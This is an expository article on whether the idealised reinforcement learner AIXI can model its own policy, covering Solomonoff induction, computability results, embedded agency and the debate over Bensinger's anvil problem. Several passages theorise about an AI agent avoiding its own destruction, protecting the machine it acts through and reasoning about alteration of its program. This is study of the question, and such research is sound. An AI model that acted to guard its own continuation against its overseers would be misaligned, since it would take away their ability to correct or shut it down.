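# Whether a universal reinforcement learner such as AIXI can learn to model its own policy

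## What a universal learner is, and what it would mean for it to model itself

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, an agent that learns by trial and error which behaviour earns reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction with decision theory. Solomonoff's theory, which dates from the 1960s, gives simpler explanations of the data more initial weight. In decision theory, an agent picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program computes its choices exactly, but it shows the limit of what learning could achieve if computing time were unlimited. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a related measure of intelligence, the Legg-Hutter score, which is the reward an agent can expect over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more,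 and AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

AIXI's definition separates the agent from the world. The world receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, but the agent's reasoning happens outside that world. Robots and people, by contrast, think using hardware that things in the world can damage. Theorists disagree about whether AIXI, given enough experience, would learn what it is, what it will do next, or that something in the world could break it. Some of the disagreement arises because "model itself" covers at least four different abilities, and the rest depends on details of the definition.

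### The interaction loop

In each cycle $t$ of general reinforcement learning, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t}$ is the sequence of all actions and percepts before cycle $t$. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every possible history. An environment $\nu$ assigns a probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ to each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action.

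Either rule may depend on the whole history. Much of the reinforcement learning literature assumes that the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, objects that this requires the agent to be more powerful than its environment. A learner does not itself fit the assumption, because its actions depend on everything it has seen so far.

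The agent's goal is reward over the long run, with later reward counting for less. For a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ after a given history is

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\,r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid h_{<t}\right].$$

The factor $(1-\gamma)$ keeps the result between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ determines how far ahead the agent looks in practice. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define the effective horizon as the number of steps after which all remaining rewards together can change the value by at most a small chosen amount. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and an amount of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps.

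### AIXI in three steps

Building AIXI starts with a hypothesis class $\mathcal{M}$, the set of environments that the agent considers possible. For AIXI, this is every environment that a program can compute or, in a sense explained later, approximate from below. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off in choosing the class. With a larger class, it is safer to assume that the true environment is included, but the agent's beliefs are harder to compute. AIXI uses an extremely large class regardless of this difficulty.

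Next, each environment receives a prior weight $w(\nu)$ of about $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$. One more bit of description halves the weight. No weight is zero, so the agent never discards an environment merely for being complicated. The universal mixture $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi) then predicts the next percept by averaging over all the environments:

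$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\;\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

When the percept arrives, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{1:t}) = w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\;\frac{\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}.$$

An environment gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the average did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. The weight of a deterministic environment that predicted a different percept drops to zero immediately, whereas a stochastic environment that loses weight usually keeps some.

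The last step is the choice of an action:

$$\pi^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) = \arg\max_{a}\; Q^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t}, a).$$

Here $Q^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a)$ is the discounted reward that the agent expects under the mixture if it takes $a$ now and the best available action at every later step. Computing it means alternating between maximising over the agent's actions and averaging over the percepts that might follow, up to the horizon. AIXI is the policy that always takes an action that maximises this value, breaking ties arbitrarily.

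All of these formulas take the actions as given, to the right of the conditioning bar. AIXI assigns no probability to its own actions, and only the percept that follows an action can change the weights. When AIXI plans, it assumes that each later action will be the best one available at the time, rather than predicting what it will do.

### An example with two levers

Suppose the class has only two members and the agent has two levers, A and B, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0.

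| | Stingy environment | Generous environment |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest program | 3 bits | 5 bits |
| Raw weight | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| Prior, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance that A pays | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Chance that B pays | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight after A has paid once | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Before the first pull, the mixture gives lever A a 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 chance of paying, and lever B a 0.5 chance. An agent that cared only about the next reward would pull B. With $\gamma = 0.9$, another plan is to pull A once and then stay with whichever lever looks better. The first pull is worth 0.26 on average, and each later pull is worth 0.54, because A will sometimes look better after the first pull. The plan's value is 0.1 × 0.26 + 0.9 × 0.54 = 0.512, against 0.5 for always pulling B, so the agent tries A.

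If A gives a reward, the weight of the generous environment rises from 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.26, or about 0.69. The mixture then assigns a probability of about 0.65 to A giving a reward again, so the agent keeps choosing A. If A gives no reward, the weight falls to about 0.03 and the agent switches to B for good.

With $\gamma = 0.5$ the agent never tries A. Even if a single pull of A revealed the true environment, pulling it would be worth only 0.42. The agent also learns nothing about which environment it is in from pulling B, since B gives a reward half the time in both.

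### What the learner is sure to learn

The main theorem about such mixtures goes back to David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) states it for agents. Suppose any policy $\pi$ interacts with the true environment $\mu$, and the prior gives $\mu$ a positive weight. Then, with probability one over the histories that $\pi$ and $\mu$ generate, the mixture's predictions converge to the true ones in total variation, meaning that the largest gap between the mixture's probability and the true probability of any future event, however distant, shrinks to zero as the history grows. The theorem does not require the environment to stay the same over time or to allow recovery from mistakes.

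The mixture is a sum, and one of its terms is $w(\mu)$ times the true environment's probability, so it never gives a run of percepts less than $w(\mu)$ times its true probability. In the lever example, if the generous environment is the true one, the mixture always gives the whole record at least a fifth of its true probability. Because this limit holds however long the record gets, the mixture cannot keep making large prediction errors forever.

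The prior also governs the speed of learning. The total prediction loss over all time has a bound proportional to $\log(1/w(\mu))$. With a weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$, that logarithm is the length of the shortest program for the true environment, so the bound is smaller for environments with shorter descriptions. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a related bound for pure prediction. If a predictor that uses the true environment would make $E$ errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most $E$ plus a term of the order of $\sqrt{E}$.

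Convergence holds only on-policy, that is, on the histories that the agent's own choices produce. For example, the impatient agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ predicts lever B perfectly, but if the environment is generous, it rates lever A at 0.26 forever, although the correct value is 0.9.

The other condition is that the true environment lies in the class. A learning problem that meets this condition is called realizable, and a prior that gives the true environment positive weight is said to have a grain of truth. The condition looks mild for ordinary environments. Leike argues that it probably holds for our world, because current theories of quantum mechanics and relativity are computable, and a finite volume with finite energy can hold only finite information and pass through finitely many states per second. But this argument covers only familiar physical systems, so it doesn't settle whether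 AIXI's class could include a world containing AIXI, whose choices are not computable.

### Degrees of "not computable"

"Not computable" covers a range of cases. Three levels come up again and again in this debate.

A function is computable if some program can take any input, stop after a finite time and return the answer to whatever precision one asks for. Adding up a restaurant bill is an example, since the total is final once the last item has been added.

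A function is lower semicomputable if a program can produce estimates of its value that never decrease and that converge to the true value from below. A botanist's running count of the plant species in a forest is similar. The count never exceeds the true number and eventually reaches it, but the botanist can never be sure that the list is complete.

A function is limit-computable if a program's estimates of its value eventually settle on the true value. The estimates may move up and down along the way, and the program doesn't signal when they have settled. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which gives a provisional answer whenever it is interrupted.

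AIXI's class consists of the lower semicomputable environments because some programs produce a few percepts and then no more, and, as *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) points out, no algorithm can filter out all such programs. The class therefore has to include them, and their probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. Theorists disagree about what the missing probability means. One reading treats it as the chance that the interaction ends, in effect a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this reading and prefer to leave the matter open.

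People often describe AIXI as having unbounded computation, which lets it complete any search, however long. Leike and Hutter note that this makes chess, go and backgammon trivial, since an agent can work through the whole game tree. But unbounded computation provides no information about the world, so driving a car or minding a nephew stays difficult. Even with unlimited time, an ordinary computer can at most approach the limit-computable functions. Anything beyond them, including AIXI's exact choices, requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a given program ever stops.

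### The agent outside the world and the agent inside it

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, uses two characters to show what the formulas leave out. Alexei plays a video game, seeing the screen and pressing the buttons. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he doesn't need to think about himself because he isn't part of the game. Emmy acts in the real world. She is part of the world she wants to influence, so which action she takes is itself a fact about that world.

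Demski and Garrabrant list four features of an agent in Emmy's position: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it is made of parts like those of everything around it. Emmy's size alone prevents her from using the recipe described above, because she cannot store even one complete hypothesis about her world, let alone a weighted list of all of them.

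AIXI is a dualistic agent like Alexei, not an embedded one like Emmy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. They mean that AIXI's actions respond to what it perceives, but its policy is fixed and nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite it. They also write that AIXI "believes" it interacts from outside, which is slightly imprecise because AIXI has no hypothesis about where it is. The separation is built into the form of the equations, and AIXI cannot doubt it because none of its hypotheses expresses it. A dualistic agent might still learn a great deal about a robot that happens to obey its commands.

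### Four things "modelling itself" could mean

The most literal sense of modeling oneself is holding one's own program. A program can contain or reconstruct its own source code through a standard trick called quining, and Demski and Garrabrant use agents of this kind in their examples. A chess program with a full listing of its own code in memory has a perfect description of itself, but to find its next move from the listing, it would have to run the code, which takes as long as choosing the move in the ordinary way. This sense fits AIXI awkwardly, because AIXI has no program to hold.

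Predicting one's own actions is different from understanding what produces them, and often easier. Someone who bites his nails before exams can predict that he will do it again without knowing how his brain produces the habit. Catt and colleagues call it self-prediction when an agent treats its own past actions as data and forecasts the next ones. Meulemans and colleagues use "self-model" for the same thing, a probability for each action the agent might take next.

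A third ability is locating oneself in the environment. Suppose a learner watches twenty identical warehouse robots through an overhead camera, and whenever it sends the command "left", robot number seven turns left. The learner can then identify that robot as its body without knowing its own source code or predicting its future commands. It would need more indirect evidence to locate the computer it runs on, which sits in a rack in another building.

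Finally, an agent may or may not expect that something can alter or end its policy. Wyeth and Hutter give a small example of ending in their paper on value under ignorance. One action gives a reward of 1 per step. Another gives a reward of 2, but each use has a 1/2 chance of stopping everything before the reward arrives. If the agent weights successive rewards by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking the safe action is worth 1 in total, and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3. An agent that plans with this environment as its model therefore avoids the risky action.

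Alteration is harder to express. Suppose a technician replaces the agent's program overnight, so that from the next morning the same history leads to different actions. AIXI's planning formula takes a maximum over actions at every future step, so it cannot represent a step at which something other than AIXI chooses the action. The nearest thing in its hypothesis class is an environment in which the agent's actions stop having any effect after the technician's visit. One point in dispute is whether that is near enough.

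Settling whether an agent has one of these abilities can leave open whether it has the others. Self-AIXI, defined by Catt and colleagues, predicts its own actions. Meulemans and colleagues still classify it as dualistic because it keeps its model of itself separate from its model of the environment, so it can predict its actions without modeling itself as part of that environment.

### The positions

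Five views recur in the literature, and they do not all concern the same ability.

- AIXI cannot model itself, because no environment in its class contains an agent like it.
- Experience is enough. AIXI can study the machinery that carries out its choices from the outside, as it studies anything else, with no hypothesis that describes it exactly.
- The agent should predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Joint AIXI does so with one universal mixture over whole histories, and Self-AIXI with separate mixtures for environments and policies.
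- The hypothesis class should grow until the agent fits inside it. The tool is a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, uses it to construct a limit-computable class of strategies that has a grain of truth in any computable game.
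- Unbounded computation hides the problem. Any real agent is smaller than its world and short of time, and a theory that waives both limits has set aside what makes self-knowledge hard.

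## The case that it cannot: no hypothesis in the class describes the agent

The longest-running objection to AIXI comes from people associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued that AIXI inherits a mistaken picture of the agent from Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Rob Bensinger developed the criticism in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), a dialogue between himself and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant later made it part of their account of embedded agents.

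These writings contain two arguments. The computability argument is that AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class, so no hypothesis can reproduce them. The argument from form is that the hypotheses would fail to describe AIXI even if its choices were easy to compute, because they take its actions as inputs and don't specify where those actions come from.

### A program can contain its own text

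Self-description might seem hopeless from the start. A complete description of a program that contains its own description would have to include the description of the description, and so on without end. But the following instruction produces an exact copy of itself:

> Write the next words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the next words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

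This trick, called quining, uses the quoted words twice, once as plain text and once inside quotation marks, so the instruction never needs a description longer than itself. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version, the recursion theorem. For any computable procedure that operates on the text of a program, there is a program that carries out the procedure on its own text. It can, for instance, measure its own length or run a copy of itself on a different input. One reader of Bensinger's dialogue pointed out that any sufficiently powerful language therefore has self-reference without special support. Since programs in general can describe themselves, something else must stop AIXI from modeling itself.

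### Why prediction is harder than description

Suppose someone claims to have a program P that predicts other programs. P takes the text of any program, always finishes, and states whether that program will output "left" or "right". For any program that does output one or the other, P is supposed to be correct. Kleene's theorem makes it possible to write a program D that does the following:

1. D reconstructs its own text.
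2. D runs P on that text and waits for the answer.
3. If P answers "left", D outputs "right". Otherwise D outputs "left".

P always finishes, so D also finishes and outputs the opposite of what P predicted. Therefore, no such P can exist. This form of proof, called diagonalization, goes back to Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains every real number.

The prediction fails because D's output depends on that prediction, not because D lacks information about its program, since D has its own complete text throughout. Simulating itself in full wouldn't help D either, because the simulated copy would begin by simulating another copy, and the process would never reach an answer.

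The proof rules out only a predictor that is right about every program. A program that outputs "left" regardless of what P answers is easy to predict, and a program that does whatever P predicts causes no contradiction. To apply the proof to AIXI, one has to show that AIXI is more like D than like these easy cases.

### AIXI's adversary

Leike and Hutter do this with an environment designed to exploit AIXI. If AIXI's policy were computable, an environment could run it and compare its output with the agent's actions. The environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the two match, and a reward of 1 at every step from the first mismatch onwards.

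This adversarial environment would be computable, so it would be in AIXI's class with some positive weight, say 0.001. If AIXI acts in it, AIXI follows its own policy by definition and receives 0 forever. On-policy convergence then guarantees that AIXI's estimate of its future reward shrinks towards 0, so it eventually falls below 0.001.

By then the adversarial environment has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight is still at least 0.001. In that environment, one deviation would bring the maximum reward at every later step, so the expected reward for deviating is at least 0.001 under the mixture. This is higher than the expected reward for staying with the policy. AIXI maximises expected reward by definition, so it would deviate from its own policy. This contradiction shows that AIXI's policy is not computable, whichever programming language one uses to measure simplicity.

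AIXI's class also contains environments that are only lower semicomputable, so an incomputable policy might still be in it. Leike and Hutter rule this out for policies that give a single action for each history. Suppose a program could eventually confirm any true statement of the form "on this history, AIXI goes left". Running the check for every available action in parallel would confirm exactly one of them, so the policy would be computable, which the adversary argument has already ruled out.

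If a world contains a second AIXI whose choices the first sees on a screen, an exact description of that world would have to generate those choices, so the class doesn't contain that description. Meulemans and colleagues give this as their reason for widening the class, and reflective oracles are one way to do so. The argument is the same whether the class consists of programs, as in Bensinger, or of lower semicomputable environments, as in Leike and Hutter. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) explains that a suitably weighted mixture over deterministic programs can be rewritten as a mixture over the larger class of random environments.

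### How far outside the class AIXI lies

In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) use the arithmetical hierarchy to measure how far AIXI is from being computable. The hierarchy ranks problems by how many layers of halting oracle they need.

| Object | How hard it is to compute | Can an environment in AIXI's class contain it exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| The universal mixture | Lower semicomputable | Yes |
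| A near-optimal policy for a known, computable environment | Computable | Yes |
| A near-optimal version of AIXI | Limit-computable; for some universal machines, at least as hard as the halting problem | Not for those machines |
| Exact AIXI | Not computable; a machine with a halting oracle can approach it in the limit | No |

The mixture is a member of its own class, so AIXI's hypotheses can represent its method of forecasting percepts. But to choose an action, AIXI has to compare values that a program can only approximate. If the estimates for two actions agree to ten decimal places, the true values may be equal or may differ at the eleventh. If they are equal, no amount of further calculation will prove it. A near-optimal agent avoids this problem by accepting any action whose value is within a small tolerance of the best.

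This makes the agent limit-computable, but membership in AIXI's class requires more than that. Leike and Hutter use another trap to prove that no computable agent can always stay within 1/9 of the best value. The environment shows the agent a signal that stands for some program. One action then gives a reward of 1/2 from then on. The other gives a reward of 1 if the program eventually halts, and otherwise the environment ends. In their mixture, the values of the two actions always differ by at least 1/8, so an agent that stays within 1/9 of the best value must always choose correctly. Its choices would then reveal which programs halt, which is impossible for a computable agent.

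This result depends on a specially constructed universal machine. For other machines, the adversary gives a weaker result. If the tolerance, which is how far the policy's value may fall below the best value, shrinks towards zero over time, it eventually becomes smaller than the adversary's weight, and the same contradiction follows. But if the tolerance stays at 0.01 and the adversary's weight is 0.001, there is no contradiction. So this proof doesn't exclude a computable policy that always comes within 0.01 of the best value, and such a policy could be part of an environment in the class.

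Leike and Hutter also state that exact AIXI isn't limit-computable, but the lower bound that shows this is for Hutter's original definition of value, again with a special universal machine. For the revised definition, the lower bound they list is only that AIXI is at least as hard to compute as the halting problem, which is also true of some limit-computable functions. Exact AIXI is uncomputable under either definition, which is enough to put it outside its own class.

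### The same gap with a time limit

Limiting the agent's computation does not seem to remove the problem. Hutter defined a bounded version, AIXItl, which considers only programs that are at most $l$ bits long and run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. In each cycle, it runs these programs and follows the one with the best guaranteed value. Since there are about $2^l$ programs to try, a cycle takes roughly $t \cdot 2^l$ steps, far more than the $t$ steps allowed for any program it considers.

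With $l = 20$ and $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, there are about $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ programs, so AIXItl spends around 1.05 trillion steps on each decision. Each program it considers may use at most a million steps, so one that tried to find AIXItl's next action by repeating its calculation would run out of time after about a millionth of the work.

Raising the time limit doesn't help, because the agent always needs about $2^l$ times as long as its hypotheses are allowed to take. With $t$ set to 1.05 trillion, the old AIXItl fits inside the new one's class, but the new one takes about $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ steps per cycle.

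Running time is a bigger obstacle to AIXItl modelling itself than the length of its source code, although Bensinger's description of it as "computable but big" could suggest that the code is too long. An instruction to try every program of up to $l$ bits hardly gets longer as $l$ grows, so for large $l$ the code fits within the limit. AIXItl could then consider a program that contains its full source code, but that program would not have time to run that code.

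### What the computability argument excludes

This argument applies directly to only one of the four kinds of self-model, predicting one's own actions. It leaves open whether an agent can hold its own program. AIXItl can store the text of its program, and although AIXI has no program to store, its definition takes only a few lines. Bensinger's character Xia similarly argues that mathematicians reason about uncomputable objects all the time and that a brain can think about a galaxy without containing one.

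The argument also doesn't rule out AIXI locating a body. "Robot number seven does whatever I command" is a simple computable hypothesis, because the environment receives the command as an input and doesn't have to compute it. "After the anvil falls, my commands have no effect" is just as easy to compute.

Leike and Hutter's results do not rule out approximate self-prediction. A policy specifies an action for every possible history, and their theorem shows that no program gives the right action for all of them. But an agent experiences only one history. If it has found a lever that reliably gives reward and pulls it every morning, "it will pull that lever" is an accurate forecast, even though it fails on histories that never occur.

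A world that contains an exact AIXI may lie outside the hypothesis class, and the agent then loses the guarantee that the convergence theorem provides. Demski and Garrabrant treat this loss of realizability as a basic difficulty for embedded agents, because much of the theory of Bayesian learning assumes realizability. The agent may still succeed without the guarantee. The computability argument shows that AIXI's hypotheses can't match its policy exactly, but how much this matters depends on how often small errors reduce the agent's reward, which might be never in a warehouse and constantly in an environment built by an adversary.

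### Why evidence about actions does not count

The argument from form doesn't depend on how hard AIXI is to compute. Leike and Hutter state that an environment in this theory is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. AIXI's updates therefore include a factor for the latest percept but none for the latest action.

For example, suppose that a light shines red or green in each cycle, and that the agent has always pulled lever A on red and lever B on green. One hypothesis is that a machine in the corner, wired to follow exactly this rule, produces the agent's actions. A rival hypothesis is that the room is the same but the actions come from outside it, with either lever equally likely in each cycle. An observer who counts the actions as data would double the odds of the machine hypothesis relative to its rival in each cycle, which multiplies them by 1,024 after ten cycles.

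AIXI would become no more confident that a machine produces its choices, even after watching itself obey the rule for a million cycles. Both hypotheses give the same probabilities for the lights and payouts once the actions are known, so every update multiplies their weights by the same factor.

V_V, a reader of Bensinger's dialogue, objected that AIXI's class does contain worlds where a machine makes the decisions. In such a world, AIXI's action counts for one step, and then the program ignores AIXI and lets a subroutine called AGENT choose. If AIXI uses its one step to drop an anvil on AGENT, later rewards fall, so AIXI has a reason not to. AGENT can be a computable approximation of AIXI, though not an exact copy.

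V_V is right about what the class contains, but it is hard to see how such a hypothesis could ever matter. An otherwise identical program could read AIXI's actions from the input instead of computing them with AGENT. As long as AGENT chooses what AIXI chooses, the two programs predict the same percepts and their relative weights don't change. When AGENT gets an action wrong, its program predicts a movement of the robot's arm that doesn't happen, and it loses weight. It also starts with less weight, since its text has to include AGENT. If that adds 200 bits, the program starts with $2^{-200}$ of the other program's weight, and this ratio can fall but never rise, because the other program always receives the correct action.

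### The anvil problem

In Bensinger's best-known illustration, AIXI runs on a computer inside a robot, with an anvil within reach. AIXI has learned enough physics to predict accurately what the anvil will do to the metal case below it. But nothing has ever destroyed its computer, so AIXI has no record of what it perceives afterwards. The worry is that it will drop the anvil on itself, perhaps to find out what happens.

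Bensinger thinks it is hard to say what AIXI would expect to perceive after the impact. It might expect to go on seeing the laboratory, perhaps more clearly without the gritty camera lens in the way, or to lift heavier things without a clumsy body. But he argues that it will not expect its experience to stop. In an earlier post he called this immortalism and listed it with two other symptoms of the same fault: AIXI cares only about its own reward signal, and it has no sound way to reason about improving its own hardware.

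Xia proposes letting AIXI observe its own hardware. A scanner could read the computer's transistors and send AIXI a 0 or a 1 for each, depending on its charge. AIXI would then learn how its hardware behaves and how this relates to everything else it sees. Bensinger accepts that AIXI could learn to predict the scanner perfectly, but he distinguishes this from believing that its thinking depends on that hardware. A woman in a brain scanner might learn to predict every flicker of the live image without being told whose brain it shows. She would have no reason to expect her own thoughts to stop if the brain on the screen were destroyed.

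AIXI is in a worse position than the woman, because someone could explain the scan to her. AIXI's planning formula can't represent an event that corrupts its memories or changes its calculation, whatever the scanner shows. Bensinger attributes this to a fixed bridge rule, the rule that connects an agent's experiences with things in the world it is modeling. AIXI's only bridge rule is that its experiences are the outputs of the environment program. It can compare any number of programs, but it can't evaluate the hypothesis that a particular pattern of charges inside one of them is its own sensation of red. In reply to a reader, Bensinger wrote that AIXI can consider every physical hypothesis, but not every hypothesis about where it is in the physical world.

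People learn about death mostly by watching others die, and they infer that they can die too because they know they are the same kind of thing. Bensinger denies that AIXI could make this inference even from an identical twin, because its class contains no exact model of the twin and it cannot represent that it is one of the two. Another reader imagined several AIXItls in a room with mirrors, each able to read the others' records of observations and rewards. If an anvil hit one of them, the rest would find only garbage in its record, and they might conclude that an anvil would do the same to their own. This seems possible, since "anvils turn the records of such machines into garbage" is a claim about percepts, which a program can express. But they would need access to the victim's record, because the sight of it being crushed would be just another observation.

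### Whether AIXI can represent an ending

Xia next proposes adding halting programs to the class. Bensinger replies that halting takes extra bits, so a program that reproduces AIXI's life and stops when the anvil lands is longer than one that reproduces the same life and carries on. If the stopping rule adds ten bits, the program starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. The two make identical predictions until the anvil lands, so AIXI's experience never changes that ratio.

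Xia points out that a learner that sees 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 should expect 2 and then perhaps zeros forever, so some endings are predictable. Bensinger answers that real lives don't count down like this. In AIXI's past, every run of zeros has eventually ended, and so has every punishment.

Part of this reply is overstated, because AIXI's standard class already includes programs that stop producing percepts. Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on the papers about embeddedness and value, noted in a later comment on the dialogue that such a program could be the most plausible hypothesis in some situations.

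AIXI also isn't indifferent to endings in hypotheses that include them, since no reward arrives after the end. Hutter's original definition of value penalizes endings too heavily. Leike and Hutter show that it counts only rewards in histories that continue forever. The original AIXI would therefore choose a reward of 0.01 and then nothing forever over a reward of 1 followed by the end of the world.

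So AIXI can represent an ending and would avoid one that it expected. The dispute is about how much weight AIXI would give to the hypothesis that a particular anvil would cause one. A reader named Cyan argued that simplicity favours this hypothesis, because a program in which anvils crush everything except one particular computer needs an extra clause for the exception and so should be longer than a program without one. Another reader replied that every hypothesis AIXI uses already has to single out that computer, since it must specify where the inputs come from and where the actions go.

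Both have a point, and the result depends on details that neither works out. A program that simulates physics and reads its output from a particular camera might produce a constant signal, noise, or nothing once the camera is destroyed. Which of these has the shortest rule depends on how the program reads the camera. Bensinger's argument doesn't establish that the reassuring continuation is the shortest.

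### What the argument from form excludes

By definition, AIXI's mixture assigns no probabilities to AIXI's own actions, so AIXI cannot predict them, even approximately. This argument is stronger than the computability argument but easier to answer, because a theorist can define a different mixture that does assign probabilities to actions, as joint AIXI and Self-AIXI do. The argument does not show whether an agent can hold its own program.

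AIXI can partly locate itself in the world. It can't form the belief "I am that machine", but it can discover that a certain machine is the only route by which its commands reach the world. In an example from a reader named dankane, AIXI finds a large computer, BRAIN, whose outputs always match its own. It suspects that its actions have their effects only through BRAIN, and it tests this by making a harmless change to BRAIN's output at an unimportant moment. After that, it has good reason to keep anvils away from BRAIN.

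Bensinger accepts that the scenario is reasonable, but says that AIXI would still treat BRAIN as a tool, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot, and would never expect a change to BRAIN to alter its own thinking. An agent takes more risks with a tool than with something it regards as itself. Dankane replied that losing all influence over future rewards is reason enough to be careful.

dankane's reply seems right about the risk of destruction, provided that AIXI learns what BRAIN does before damaging it. An agent that protects the only machine through which it can act will behave much like an agent that fears death. Alteration is different. Suppose a technician offers to install a faster chip with a fault that will reverse every preference from the next day onwards. AIXI could mistake this for a world where its commands come out reversed, and it would plan to compensate by sending the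 opposite commands. But the altered machine would be doing the planning by then, and it would have no reason to compensate.

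## The case that experience is enough: learning about oneself from the outside

The reader who imagined AIXI testing the computer BRAIN was relying on ordinary learning, in which AIXI watches a machine, experiments on it and finds out what depends on it. Marcus Hutter reportedly thinks this is enough in practice. An agent with a camera sees its own arm move when it sends a command, much as someone writing a letter sees the hand, the pen and the words on the page. AIXI may never find a pattern in its own commands, but it will find patterns in their visible results. The resulting model would cover its whole body, except perhaps the part that produces and stores the commands.

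Hutter also draws a comparison with history. People long believed that an immaterial soul did their thinking, which separates mind from world much as AIXI's equations do, and they mostly got along fine. He therefore doesn't expect AIXI to drop an anvil on its computer. (Critics answer that people also had pain to protect them.)

Both arguments come from Cole Wyeth's accounts of conversations with Hutter. Hutter is more guarded in print. In their paper on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter write that a general AI should presumably be aware that it exists inside its environment and that its computations obey the laws of physics. They also accept that AIXI is harder to compute than its hypotheses. These statements are consistent with the reported view, since a theory can leave out something that rarely matters in practice, but they don't defend it.

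Hutter's published position on death has changed. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter argued that the missing probability in AIXI's mixture is naturally read as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. By 2025 Hutter had co-authored the paper on value, which finds no strong argument for this reading.

### What the anonymous specialists added

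Three AIXI researchers commented anonymously on Bensinger's criticism. One agreed that AIXI cannot fully understand its own workings, but suspected that no agent can, perhaps for reasons connected with Gödel's theorems. The researcher had no formal version of this claim. People don't grasp every detail of their own minds either, but they can learn how their observations depend on what they did and saw before, and AIXI does the same.

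This is a good answer to the complaint that AIXI's self-knowledge would be incomplete. But Bensinger's complaint was that AIXI could know every detail of its hardware and still not believe that its thinking depends on that hardware.

The same researcher also replied to this, with an example in which someone modifies AIXI's chip so that, after cycle 718, the command for the left arm moves the right arm. For AIXI this is just an environment in which the command has a new effect from then on. AIXI's environment class contains that environment, along with those for every other computable transformation of commands. AIXI couldn't learn an uncomputable transformation, but neither could a computable agent.

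The reply works only if AIXI remembers the command it sent. If its record instead shows the action the arm performed, AIXI has no evidence that anything interfered with the command. Wyeth's work on this problem, described below, is largely about which of these records AIXI should use.

Another of the three expected an AIXI with a body to model that body well enough to reason about modifying it. Its models of itself and of other AIXIs would become increasingly accurate without ever being exact. The researcher compared AIXI to a child who starts with a self-centred picture of the world and slowly finds that a third-person picture is more useful. The researcher also thought suitable experience could bring AIXI arbitrarily close to certainty that it was about to die, but said this claim needed a formal proof or disproof.

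### How an inexact hypothesis can still be useful

The convergence theorem does not apply to a world that contains an exact AIXI, because no hypothesis in the class describes that world. A weaker guarantee survives. Write $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ for the probability that environment $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ when it receives the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The lower bound behind the theorem, that the mixture gives any run of percepts at least $w(\nu)$ times the probability that $\nu$ gives it, holds for every hypothesis $\nu$, true or not. In bits,

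$$\log_2\frac{1}{\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}\;\le\;\log_2\frac{1}{\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}\;+\;\log_2\frac{1}{w(\nu)}.$$

The left side is the mixture's total surprisal on the data so far. It exceeds the total surprisal of any hypothesis by at most the last term, which is about the length of that hypothesis. If a 300-bit model of a robot predicts the camera image well but not perfectly, AIXI's predictions will be worse than that model's by at most about 300 bits in total over AIXI's lifetime.

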